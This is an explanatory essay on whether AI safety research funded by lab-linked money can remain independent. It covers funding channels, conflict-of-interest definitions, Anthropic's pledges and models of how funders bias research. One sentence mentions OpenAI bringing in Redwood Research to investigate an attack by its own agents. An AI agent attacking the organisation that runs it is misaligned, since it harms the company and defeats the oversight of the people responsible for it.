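# Whether AI safety research funded by lab-linked money can stay independent

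## What counts as lab-linked money, and what would independence from it mean?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some of the money for it comes from frontier labs (or simply labs), companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI systems. Some comes from people and foundations that own shares in those companies. All of this is lab-linked money, and the dispute is whether researchers who depend on it can still criticize the labs and choose their own questions.

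Suppose some of a lab's employees, who are also shareholders, offer an unconditional gift to a nonprofit that tests the lab's models for dangerous capabilities, and the lab has no part in the offer. Two nonprofits have different rules for such gifts. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the evaluator to accept gifts from lab employees. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. (Transluce does not specify whether those holdings were shares.) METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI agents can do, tells would-be donors that it cannot accept gifts made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Both organisations present their rules as protecting their independence, so either they mean different things by independence or they disagree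 about what threatens it.

### Why philanthropy pays for safety research

Much AI safety research is measurement. METR, for example, studies which computer tasks an AI agent can finish, whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether people could detect and contain those actions. Other researchers work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended) or on the rules companies and governments should adopt.

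Labs have their own reasons to pay for some safety research, but no one has an obvious reason to pay for a public warning that a model is dangerous, because everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Alexander Berger, who heads the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes roughly this argument. The Next Web reported his view that philanthropy funds public goods until regulators are ready. Berger pointed out that the American and British government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and said of the labs that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He is defending his own line of work, but the public-goods argument doesn't depend on his support.

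Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it began as a vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched in 2011 to give away his fortune. It came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where a dollar does the most good, and whose members judged AI safety important, tractable and neglected. Without that judgement, according to Transformer, the field probably would not exist in its present form. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, so the money reaches coverage of the field as well. Coefficient Giving's staff have also published views on the research itself. *Capability evaluations are not on track* calls for better methods of testing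 what models can do.

### Four channels

Lab-linked money reaches researchers by four channels, and the giver stands at a different distance from the lab in each.

The most direct form of lab-linked money is a payment from the lab itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators inside the lab, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models have dangerous biological capabilities, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses which companies pay. The lab under study decides whether to pay again, both when it pays a fee for one piece of work and when it gives a research grant that supports an organisation for a time.

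Labs also give things other than money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses large numbers of free tokens from them (the units of text that companies bill for when someone uses a model). Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release. Credits for a public model are close to cash, since a researcher could in principle buy the same use with someone else's grant, but only the lab can give access to an unreleased model. Coefficient Giving's staff have noted that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and that rising security requirements will tighten them. An evaluator that takes no money from a lab can therefore still need its goodwill. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, said her organisation was "definitely not immune" from conflicting incentives, and she listed free model access among them.

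In the third channel, a founder or employee who holds lab equity (shares in a lab) gives away personal wealth. The lab does not make the decision and may not know of it. But the donor's remaining wealth, and therefore future gifts, depends on the lab's value, so a finding that frightened investors or led to regulation could cost the donor money. METR's practice shows how hard it is to draw the line. Barnes, writing under an earlier policy, said METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed under half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it generally kept to much tighter limits. Its present rule excludes every employee. On a natural reading, the words "at the direction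 of" in that rule would also cover a gift from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which a donor gives irrevocably while keeping the right to recommend where the money goes.

The most distant link to a lab is through a foundation that holds equity in it. Moskovitz has said of his stake: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Berger added that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. Both remarks appear in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which reports accusations without having evaluated whether they are true. If Moskovitz is right, nobody personally profits when the shares rise, and the staff who choose the grants may own none. The foundation would still have more to give away if the lab prospered. Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Protos found that the Good Ventures Foundation's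 latest available tax filing names hundreds of public stocks but lists private holdings only in generic categories, and does not mention Anthropic.

Distance in this sense does not measure influence, because a small company grant among twenty others may matter less to an organisation than one foundation that pays most of its salaries.

Some donors also fit more than one channel. Transluce counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, reasoning that substantially the same people govern the foundation and the company, so its policy would treat a grant from the foundation as company money. Transluce defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for the developer when they gave. That definition excludes a founder who left last year with all their shares and an early investor who never worked there, although either may stand to gain or lose more from the lab's value than a new hire does.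 METR's public rule also names only employees. Both policies classify donors by employment, which is easier to check than ownership.

### A conflict of interest is a situation

People tend to hear "conflict of interest" as an accusation. The standard definition, which comes from medicine, is meant to prevent that. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009), by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. The committee drew on *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), in which the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a set of conditions in which a secondary interest "tends to" have undue influence on such judgement. The committee's definition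 requires slightly less, since a risk of undue influence is enough.

The primary interest is whatever the profession exists to serve. For someone who tests AI models, that is presumably an accurate account of what they can do and how they might cause harm. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. The committee thought it reasonable for policies to concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than friendship or ambition. It did not assume that money corrupts people more. It also cited research suggesting that small gifts can sway decisions and that people may not notice when they are influenced.

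On this definition, the nonprofit in the opening case has a conflict of interest from the moment it accepts the gift, even if every report it writes is scrupulous. Saying so is a judgement about the nonprofit's position and doesn't question its staff's honesty.

Researchers in that position often ask others to look at their record. The committee replied that outsiders can seldom establish motives, because research involves many small decisions that nobody could practically review, and a serious attempt would badly invade people's privacy. A better reply is to ask others to judge the work itself. The committee answered that many people who rely on a professional judgement cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, where a reader has to trust that the author leaned one way for good reasons. These problems seem to carry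 over to AI testing, where an evaluator may have seen an unreleased model that no reader can examine. The committee was also wary of separating "actual" from "perceived" conflicts, because people who cannot see a decision-maker's motives can judge only by the circumstances.

An evaluator who has promised to keep a lab's secrets, and then learns something the public ought to know, faces what the committee called a conflict of obligation, in which each duty has a fair claim to come first. This is not a conflict of interest, because she would face it even if no one had ever paid her.

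### Four abilities

A conflict of interest puts independence at risk. Independence means being able to choose a question, carry out the work, publish a result that harms the funder, and still have the means to continue. Most published policies protect some of these four abilities better than others.

The choice of research question is the hardest part of independence to write a rule for. Transluce accepts no funding that would forbid an area of scientific inquiry. This kind of rule stops a funder from forbidding a topic, but a topic still goes unstudied if no funder will pay for it.

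Carrying out the work takes staff, computing power and access to the model. SecureBio chooses its own methods, asks labs for versions of a model without safety filters, and says in its public report if it thinks its access was inadequate. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs, and that the amount it can raise from donors limits how well it can compete with lab pay.

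SecureBio shows its reports to the developer before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information. It does not let developers remove unfavourable findings, and if it redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

The last ability is to survive financially after an adverse result. Suppose four researchers live on a yearly grant from a donor who holds equity in a lab. They choose to test whether the lab's safeguards against misuse work, get the access they ask for, and publish an unedited report that the safeguards fail. When the grant runs out, the donor declines to renew it, no other funder steps in, and the group closes. The researchers were free to choose, test and publish, but they were not financially secure enough to keep working afterwards. The donor may simply have lost interest in the subject, in which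 case the group would have closed whatever it had found. Outsiders could not tell, and other groups with similar donors might avoid research that could produce adverse results.

Evaluators face this risk in practice. A plan in Tech Policy Press for funding independent assessments describes many assessors as relatively small, and so vulnerable to becoming directly dependent on money from the companies whose products they test. SecureBio refuses any engagement whose funding depends on the results. This policy protects its fee for the current assessment, but the company can still choose not to hire it again.

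### Safety-washing and firewalls

Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly serves a company's reputation or capabilities. The closest thing to a study of it is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which covers technology companies more broadly and compares their support for academic research with the tobacco industry's. The first purpose of such support that Abdalla and Abdalla drew from the tobacco literature was to make a company look socially responsible. They argued that industry money warps research whatever anyone intends, but did not claim that technology companies set out to distort research, which they said they could not prove.

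Safety-washing and lack of independence are separate problems. A lab can quote an independent group's study in its advertising and leave out the unfavorable findings. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Even a group that depends on a lab for every salary may still do work that makes the lab's models safer, and that work would not be safety-washing.

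A firewall is an arrangement that keeps a funder from influencing which research a group chooses, how it does the work and whether it publishes. A simple example is Transluce's refusal of any money that carries editorial control. Transluce also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Disclosure makes a conflict known to readers but doesn't remove it. Transluce, for example, publishes the share of its revenue that comes from lab employees. Abdalla and Abdalla, following an argument from medical ethics, preferred what they called sequestration, which means ending the financial relationship or cutting it back severely. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees is sequestration for that one form of support, but METR still accepts free tokens.

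A firewall can protect the choice of question, the work and the publication while a grant lasts, but it does not oblige anyone to renew the grant. In *Why donate?*, METR attributes its independence to support from a wide range of independent donors. Such support protects an organisation's survival more directly, provided that the donors' wealth does not all depend on the same few companies.

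## How much lab-linked money is there for AI safety research, and who decides where it goes?

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth about $112 billion at that price. That is about fourteen times what Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known grantmaker, has directed to all its causes since 2014 (a little over $8 billion). The $112 billion and $8 billion figures appear in an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

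The founders have not promised any particular part of that money to safety research, and they can still change their minds. Donations can be pledged, transferred or spent. Pledged money still belongs to someone who has said they will give it. Transferred money has gone to a charity, a foundation or a donor-advised fund and can't go back to the donor, though it may sit there for years. Spent money has paid for somebody's work. Nearly all the very large sums in this debate are pledges.

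### The founders' pledge

Anthropic told investors in a prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its founders' giving pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that the timing and recipients remain uncertain (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The founders might give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else.

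The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the value of the pledge rises and falls with the share price. Transformer based its early 2026 estimate on Forbes's guess at each founder's stake. The last two rows of the table below multiply 80% of the founders' shares by prices reported in *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

| Date | Price or valuation used | Value of the 80% pledge |
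|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | $380 billion for the company | $37.8 billion |
| October 2026 | Latest private price, about $59 a share | $79.4 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Listing price, $83 a share | $112 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | Opening price, $111.50 a share | about $151 billion |
| 24 November 2026 | $82 a share, before the market opened | about $111 billion |

The pledge lost about $40 billion in value in five days, five times the total Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. It was still worth almost exactly what it had been at the listing price.

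Reports of the fall can mislead because journalists measure the company's value in two ways. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gave a market capitalization of $1.2 trillion and a fully diluted valuation of about $1.6 trillion on 20 November, when the shares were at $87.28. The higher figure also counts shares that people have a right to receive but do not yet hold. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put the company at about $1.76 trillion after its first day and closer to $1 trillion later, but she appears to have used a different measure for each date. The real drop was much smaller than the difference between her two figures.

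Each founder decides where their own money goes, and they would lose little influence over Anthropic by giving it away. Sataua reported that the seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company of their own, and that each can stay in that company as long as they hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the listing. However, a separate trust can appoint most of the board. If all seven gave exactly 80%, they would also keep about $28 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing price, an average of $4 billion each.

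Little is public about what they will support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, where he argued that people who grow rich from the technology have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. He sold more than $280 million of stock the day after the debut, but he may or may not give that money away. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children.

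### Employees and the company match

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in a program in which the company matches their gifts of equity, according to the Associated Press (2026). Anthropic makes its matching contributions in its own shares, so the other shareholders bear the cost. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash charitable expense.

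Anthropic used to add three shares for every share an employee gave to charity, on up to half of the employee's equity grant. By early 2025 it offered new staff a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of the grant. Under the old terms, an employee with a grant of 1,000 shares could give 500 and the company would add 1,500, so charity received 2,000. Under the new terms, she can give 250 with a match of 250, so charity receives 500. Early employees, who are likely to hold the most valuable grants, kept the old terms.

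Anthropic said in October 2026 that the founders' pledge, the employee program and a new corporate fund would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the listing valuation, 20% is about $300 billion. Subtracting $75 billion for the corporate fund and $112 billion for the founders leaves something like $100 billion for employees' gifts and the company's match. This estimate could be off by tens of billions, because the 20% is rounded and Anthropic may have counted shares differently for each part. Still, employees may end up giving about as much as the founders, and they get much less attention.

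Most of this money can't be donated yet, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many of them must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reported that about 1.6 billion shares held by employees and other existing holders could become eligible for sale in the first 76 days. Up to 3 billion more follow after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever comes first. A safety group budgeting for early 2027 would be unwise to count on much of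 this money.

Employees choose their own recipients, but few have time to study hundreds of nonprofits, so advisers have a lot of say. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds such as Daffy. Coefficient Giving invites donors of more than $250,000 a year to join funds whose grants its staff have researched, and Transformer expected Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, which offer similar services, to benefit as well. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees, but that his relationships with the advisers who help donors plan their giving were perhaps more important.

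Many of these advisers, and a fair number of the employees, come from effective altruism. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. That is a small share of Anthropic's thousands of staff, but attendees are probably more likely than their colleagues to give to AI safety. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has said he does not expect his organisation to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". If he is right, more people will choose the recipients than do today, although many of them will know one another.

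Gifts from employees had reached evaluators such as Transluce well before anyone could sell Anthropic shares on a stock exchange.

### Early investors

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated the stake's value at $500 million in mid-November of that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". A year later the stake would have been worth billions, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that holds it.

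The couple have already transferred this money, while the Anthropic founders have yet to transfer most of theirs. It is also a fairly small part of what the couple have to give. Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures, their foundation, at about $10 billion more, so in late 2025 the Anthropic stake was 2% to 3% of the total. Today it may be a tenth or more. If Meta counts as a frontier lab, any Facebook shares the couple still own are also lab equity, and the proportion is higher. They own no stake in OpenAI, although Good Ventures gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

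Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants. Tuna chairs it and meets Berger every week to discuss strategy and the pace of spending, but she doesn't usually talk to grantees. Program staff therefore choose most of the grants, working under a chair whose household supplies most of the money. The New York Times called Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, so this small group of staff are probably the most important grantmakers in the field at present. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one of their grants, for $36 million, went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate an attack by its own agents.

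Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the same 2021 round and has for years been among the larger private donors to AI safety. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes tens of millions of dollars in a typical year. Several recommenders each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant, and an algorithm combines their estimates into a proposed set of grants. The funders make the final decision, so Tallinn shares the selection with people who may disagree with him but still controls how much he gives and where it goes.

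### Bodies the companies created

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the corporate fund in the 20% total. Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline that Anthropic has not yet disclosed. Anthropic's success would then add to the fund's wealth by increasing both the number of shares it owns and the value of each.

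Nobody outside Anthropic knows who will choose the fund's recipients. The company promised details of the fund's governance within months and ruled out lobbying and political giving. Its one example of a cause was the effect of AI on workers, and it suggested donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. It did not mention safety research. The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, a private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment, while an LLC has no such requirement and can disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, who holds a chair in accounting at Ohio State University, told the reporters that Anthropic's announcement was more a plan to act later than an action. This section counts the whole sum as a pledge because shares that a company moves to its own subsidiary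 remain under its ownership.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received about a quarter of the company's equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The foundation committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to what OpenAI calls technical solutions to AI resilience, which it compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. OpenAI did not announce how the money would be split between the two areas or set a deadline for spending it. Resilience in this sense could include research on whether models are safe, but it could equally include products that help hospitals or banks withstand misuse of AI. In 2026, the foundation announced that it would give $1 billion in grants across all its causes, or 4% of the $25 billion. The foundation's staff choose the recipients, overseen by a board made up largely of the company's own directors.

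### Money set aside for safety research

The programs that labs have funded specifically to support outside safety research are tiny compared with these pledges. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, partly funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The grants were for academics, nonprofits and individuals working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI staff chose the recipients. The company dissolved its Superalignment team the following May, which shows how easily such a program can end.

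The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists, including Schmidt and Tallinn. At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund and its grant competitions. After Meridian closed in 2025, the forum took over, so the companies' own association now manages the fund.

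The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, roughly a fifth. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the project, alongside British and Canadian public bodies and private philanthropies. The institute selects the projects with the help of outside experts, so contributing labs do not choose which researchers get the money.

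Together, the three programs total less than $60 million over about three years, including contributions from governments and philanthropists. That is about 0.05% of the founders' pledge. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research was larger than the Superalignment grants and the AI Safety Fund combined.

### Set against the field as a whole

There is no authoritative total for yearly spending on AI safety research. Informal tallies from 2024 and 2025 put philanthropic giving in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year at most, and they differ over whether to count policy work, training programs and research on biological weapons. Including the labs' own safety teams would raise the total a lot, but the labs do not publish comparable budgets. Giving by the field's biggest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, provides a rough check on the philanthropic tallies. Forbes reported that they gave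 more than $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025. Global health has received the largest share of their giving so far, so AI safety probably received well under half.

If Anthropic's seven founders gave 1% of their pledge to safety research over ten years, that would be about $112 million a year at the listing price. All philanthropists together were perhaps giving that much a couple of years ago, so the founders could double the field's philanthropic income.

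The larger forecasts cover giving to all causes, not only AI safety. Berger uses a model to estimate that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, which OpenAI may not do until 2027. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put intended giving at $37 billion a year or more. Intentions are a weak guide to what donors do, however. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

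Money with no connection to the labs appears to be growing much more slowly. The UK AI Security Institute, among the best-funded government bodies of its kind, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, most of which pays for its own staff and testing. Large private donors with no link to the labs are hard to find. Schmidt made his fortune at Google, which owns DeepMind. Patrick Collison of Stripe and Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page, have joined Coefficient Giving's funds, but the two funds Forbes named in connection with such donors work on lead poisoning and economic growth. A safety group that wanted to replace a large grant from a lab's shareholders with money from elsewhere would have only a few places to apply.

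## How can a funder shape research without giving orders?

A safety group with few other places to apply has reason to care what its funder wants, even if the funder never says. Some kinds of influence work even when no one cares what the funder wants, and the researchers may never notice them. The most visible kind is a contract that lets the funder read a paper and stop its publication.

### Deciding what gets published and heard

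Technology companies can give their own researchers orders. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes company scientists who work under nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish. It cites documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress, alleging that the company hid research on risks to children and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that it would have deleted such material only to protect minors' privacy. Company researchers can recognize this kind of control when someone refuses them approval or a lawyer sends them such advice, and outside grantees can read a contract and refuse to sign it.

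A funder can choose which papers to promote even if it can't stop a paper from being published. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how far someone could mislead policymakers using only real results from honest scientists.

In the model, scientists compare an old treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. They know only that the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old. Each starts with a random degree of belief in the new treatment. In every round, those who favour it run a trial, and all the scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence), using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Policymakers start out doubting the new treatment, run no trials and listen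 to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

A propagandist can use the misleading results that honest research produces by chance. If a treatment works 55% of the time, a trial of ten patients has about a 26% chance of fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists running such trials will therefore produce about five misleading results a round.

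Weatherall and colleagues describe a policymaker's belief as a tug of war:

next belief = Y_P × Y_S × present belief

Y_S is the average pull of the scientists and is always above 1. Y_P is the average pull of the propagandist and is always below 1. To see the size of these pulls, take a policymaker who gives the new treatment a 25% chance of being better and listens to ten of the twenty scientists, all of whom are testing it. An average round of evidence from those ten would raise her belief to about 71%. If the propagandist also sends her the five bad results, it falls to about 9%. If she listens to all twenty scientists, it rises to about 44% despite the propagandist, compared with 95% without. (These figures apply the model's rules to a single round and are not results from the paper.)

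In many settings, after many rounds, the simulated scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist did worse when policymakers consulted more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old, and when trials were large. Only about 13% of trials with 100 patients mislead, compared with fewer than one in a thousand trials with 1,000 patients. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist if policymakers still consulted the same number, because the propagandist had more trials to choose from.

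Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run trials and publish selectively. If the propagandist had enough money for 1,000 patients, the best plan was to run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish the failures. However, sharing other people's results was often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

The policymakers in this model are unusually trusting, since they never ask why one source sends only unfavourable results. They can also count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When the modellers removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern remained. The modellers accept that a model cannot establish what caused the delay in regulating tobacco. Their model also assumes many small, independent studies of the same question. AI safety research probably fits that assumption where many groups test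 public AI systems, but fits it badly where a single evaluator has access to an unreleased system.

A scientist whose study the propagandist chose would notice only that people were reading it.

### Choosing the question

A funder can also pay for sound research on other causes of a harm linked to its product. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute researcher who established that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was useful to cigarette makers because it gave them another cause to point to. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Coca-Cola's funding of research on inactivity and obesity works the same way.

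Smaller choices about how to test a question can matter as much. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the statistical standards in different studies of Meta's platforms. In its own research on benefits to well-being, Meta accepted a result if chance would produce one like it less than 10% of the time. Collaborations on possible harm to the 2020 election used stricter corrections for the number of things tested. One found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The correction raised the probability of getting such a result by chance from 1.5% to 7.6%, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, though it would have met the standard used for well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and a researcher who did so would have felt careful. The bias, if there was one, lay in applying different standards to benefits and harms.

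A funder can shape research by choosing which questions to fund. To a safety researcher, that choice would look like a call for proposals that happens to suit her. She would have more trouble noticing the questions for which nobody issued a call.

### Choosing the researcher

When researchers already differ in their methods, a funder can shape research by funding those whose methods it prefers, without pressuring anyone to change. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection and illustrate it with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

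Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so in the 1970s some cardiologists thought suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might sometimes make matters worse, and his colleagues judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should assess the drugs. Researchers with other views attended but did not present. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

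The quick measure became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. A large trial then showed that the drugs increased deaths, and estimates of how many people they killed overall range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had bought them, and Morganroth already held his views before he took the money.

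Readers might still suspect that money had unconsciously influenced these people. Holman and Bruner therefore simulated researchers whom money could not influence:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. In truth patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. Each researcher's method gives somewhat different success rates, drawn at random around the true ones. The wider the spread, the more diverse the methods.
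2. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option she believes is better, and updates on her own results and her colleagues'. At the start researchers run between 50 and 100 trials a round.
3. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer who replaces her copies the method of someone already there, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs more trials.
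4. A company funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. The funding pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round.

The extra trials give the funded researcher more influence over her colleagues' beliefs and over newcomers. Suppose nineteen researchers remain and each runs 75 trials. A newcomer has about a 5% chance of copying any given one of them. If the company gives one researcher 100 extra trials, the chance that the newcomer copies her rises to between 11% and 12%.

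Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still. The company had no effect when everybody used the same method, because there were no differences in method to select for.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to their model. When the funder rewarded the most productive researchers, it made the bias worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. When the funder judged productivity without counting company-funded trials, the research community did much better. A new philanthropist who enters AI safety and funds whoever has the best publication record could repeat the first policy without knowing it.

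The company in this model knows every researcher's bias in advance, which no real company could. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) had the company learn from results instead, and the company still moved the community towards the wrong answer. A second funder who chose at random seemed to counteract the effect. They also doubted that a public agency could reliably find out which work a company had paid for.

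Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that rules for bringing drugs to market also limit this kind of bias, because they reduce the variety of methods. AI safety researchers have no comparable agreement on how to show that a model is safe, so a funder has many methods to choose from. However, we can't tell from any of these simulations how large the effect would be in a real field.

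### An illustration: grant renewals

Selection also works when donors merely renew some grants more often than others. In a hypothetical field, fifty groups are critical of the labs and fifty are friendly to them. Donors renew 70% of the critical groups' grants each round and 90% of the friendly groups'. A group that loses its grant closes, and no group changes its views.

| Rounds of renewal | Critical groups left | Friendly groups left | Friendly share |
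|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 35 | 45 | 56% |
| 3 | about 17 | about 36 | 68% |
| 5 | about 8 | about 30 | 78% |

This selection effect changes the field's output through who gets funded, though nobody has changed their mind. The field also shrinks from 100 groups to about 38. If donors replaced every closed group, half with critics and half with friends, the friendly share would reach 67% after five rounds and level off at 75%. If the surviving groups instead trained the newcomers and passed on their own views, the friendly share would reach 78% after five rounds and 93% after ten.

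Most of the critical groups have their grants renewed in any one round. Each of the fifteen that don't can find an ordinary explanation, such as a weak application or a donor with new interests. Someone who had all hundred records might be suspicious after the first round, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times. With ten groups on each side, a gap of nine renewals to seven could easily be chance. Even a clear gap wouldn't show that donors disliked criticism, because the critical groups might have done worse work.

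### Caution, gratitude and friends

If the critical groups notice the gap in renewal rates, some will soften their reports before the next renewal. They will then look friendly and keep their grants, so the rates will move closer together and the evidence of selection will fade as its influence grows. This makes self-censorship difficult to study from outside. It can feel like tact or good planning to a researcher who moves a sentence about a lab from the summary to an appendix, or puts off a project until the grant is safe. She could ask herself whether she would have done the same if the renewal had already arrived.

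The Institute of Medicine committee's concern about small gifts applies even when recipients expect nothing more from the donor. An unrestricted gift from a lab employee comes with no conditions to refuse, but its recipients may feel grateful. If the lab later does something questionable, they may give it the benefit of the doubt a little sooner than they would a rival. They would attribute this to knowing that the people there are decent, and those people may in fact be decent.

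The least visible influence comes from shared friends, conferences and neighbourhoods, often within effective altruism. Someone who hears the same assumptions from colleagues, funders and housemates will probably come to share some of them and feel that she has learned something. She may be right, but she will find it very hard to tell whether good arguments or agreeable company persuaded her. This can happen without money, but money pays for many of the conferences and determines who can afford to stay.

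### What shareholders say about themselves

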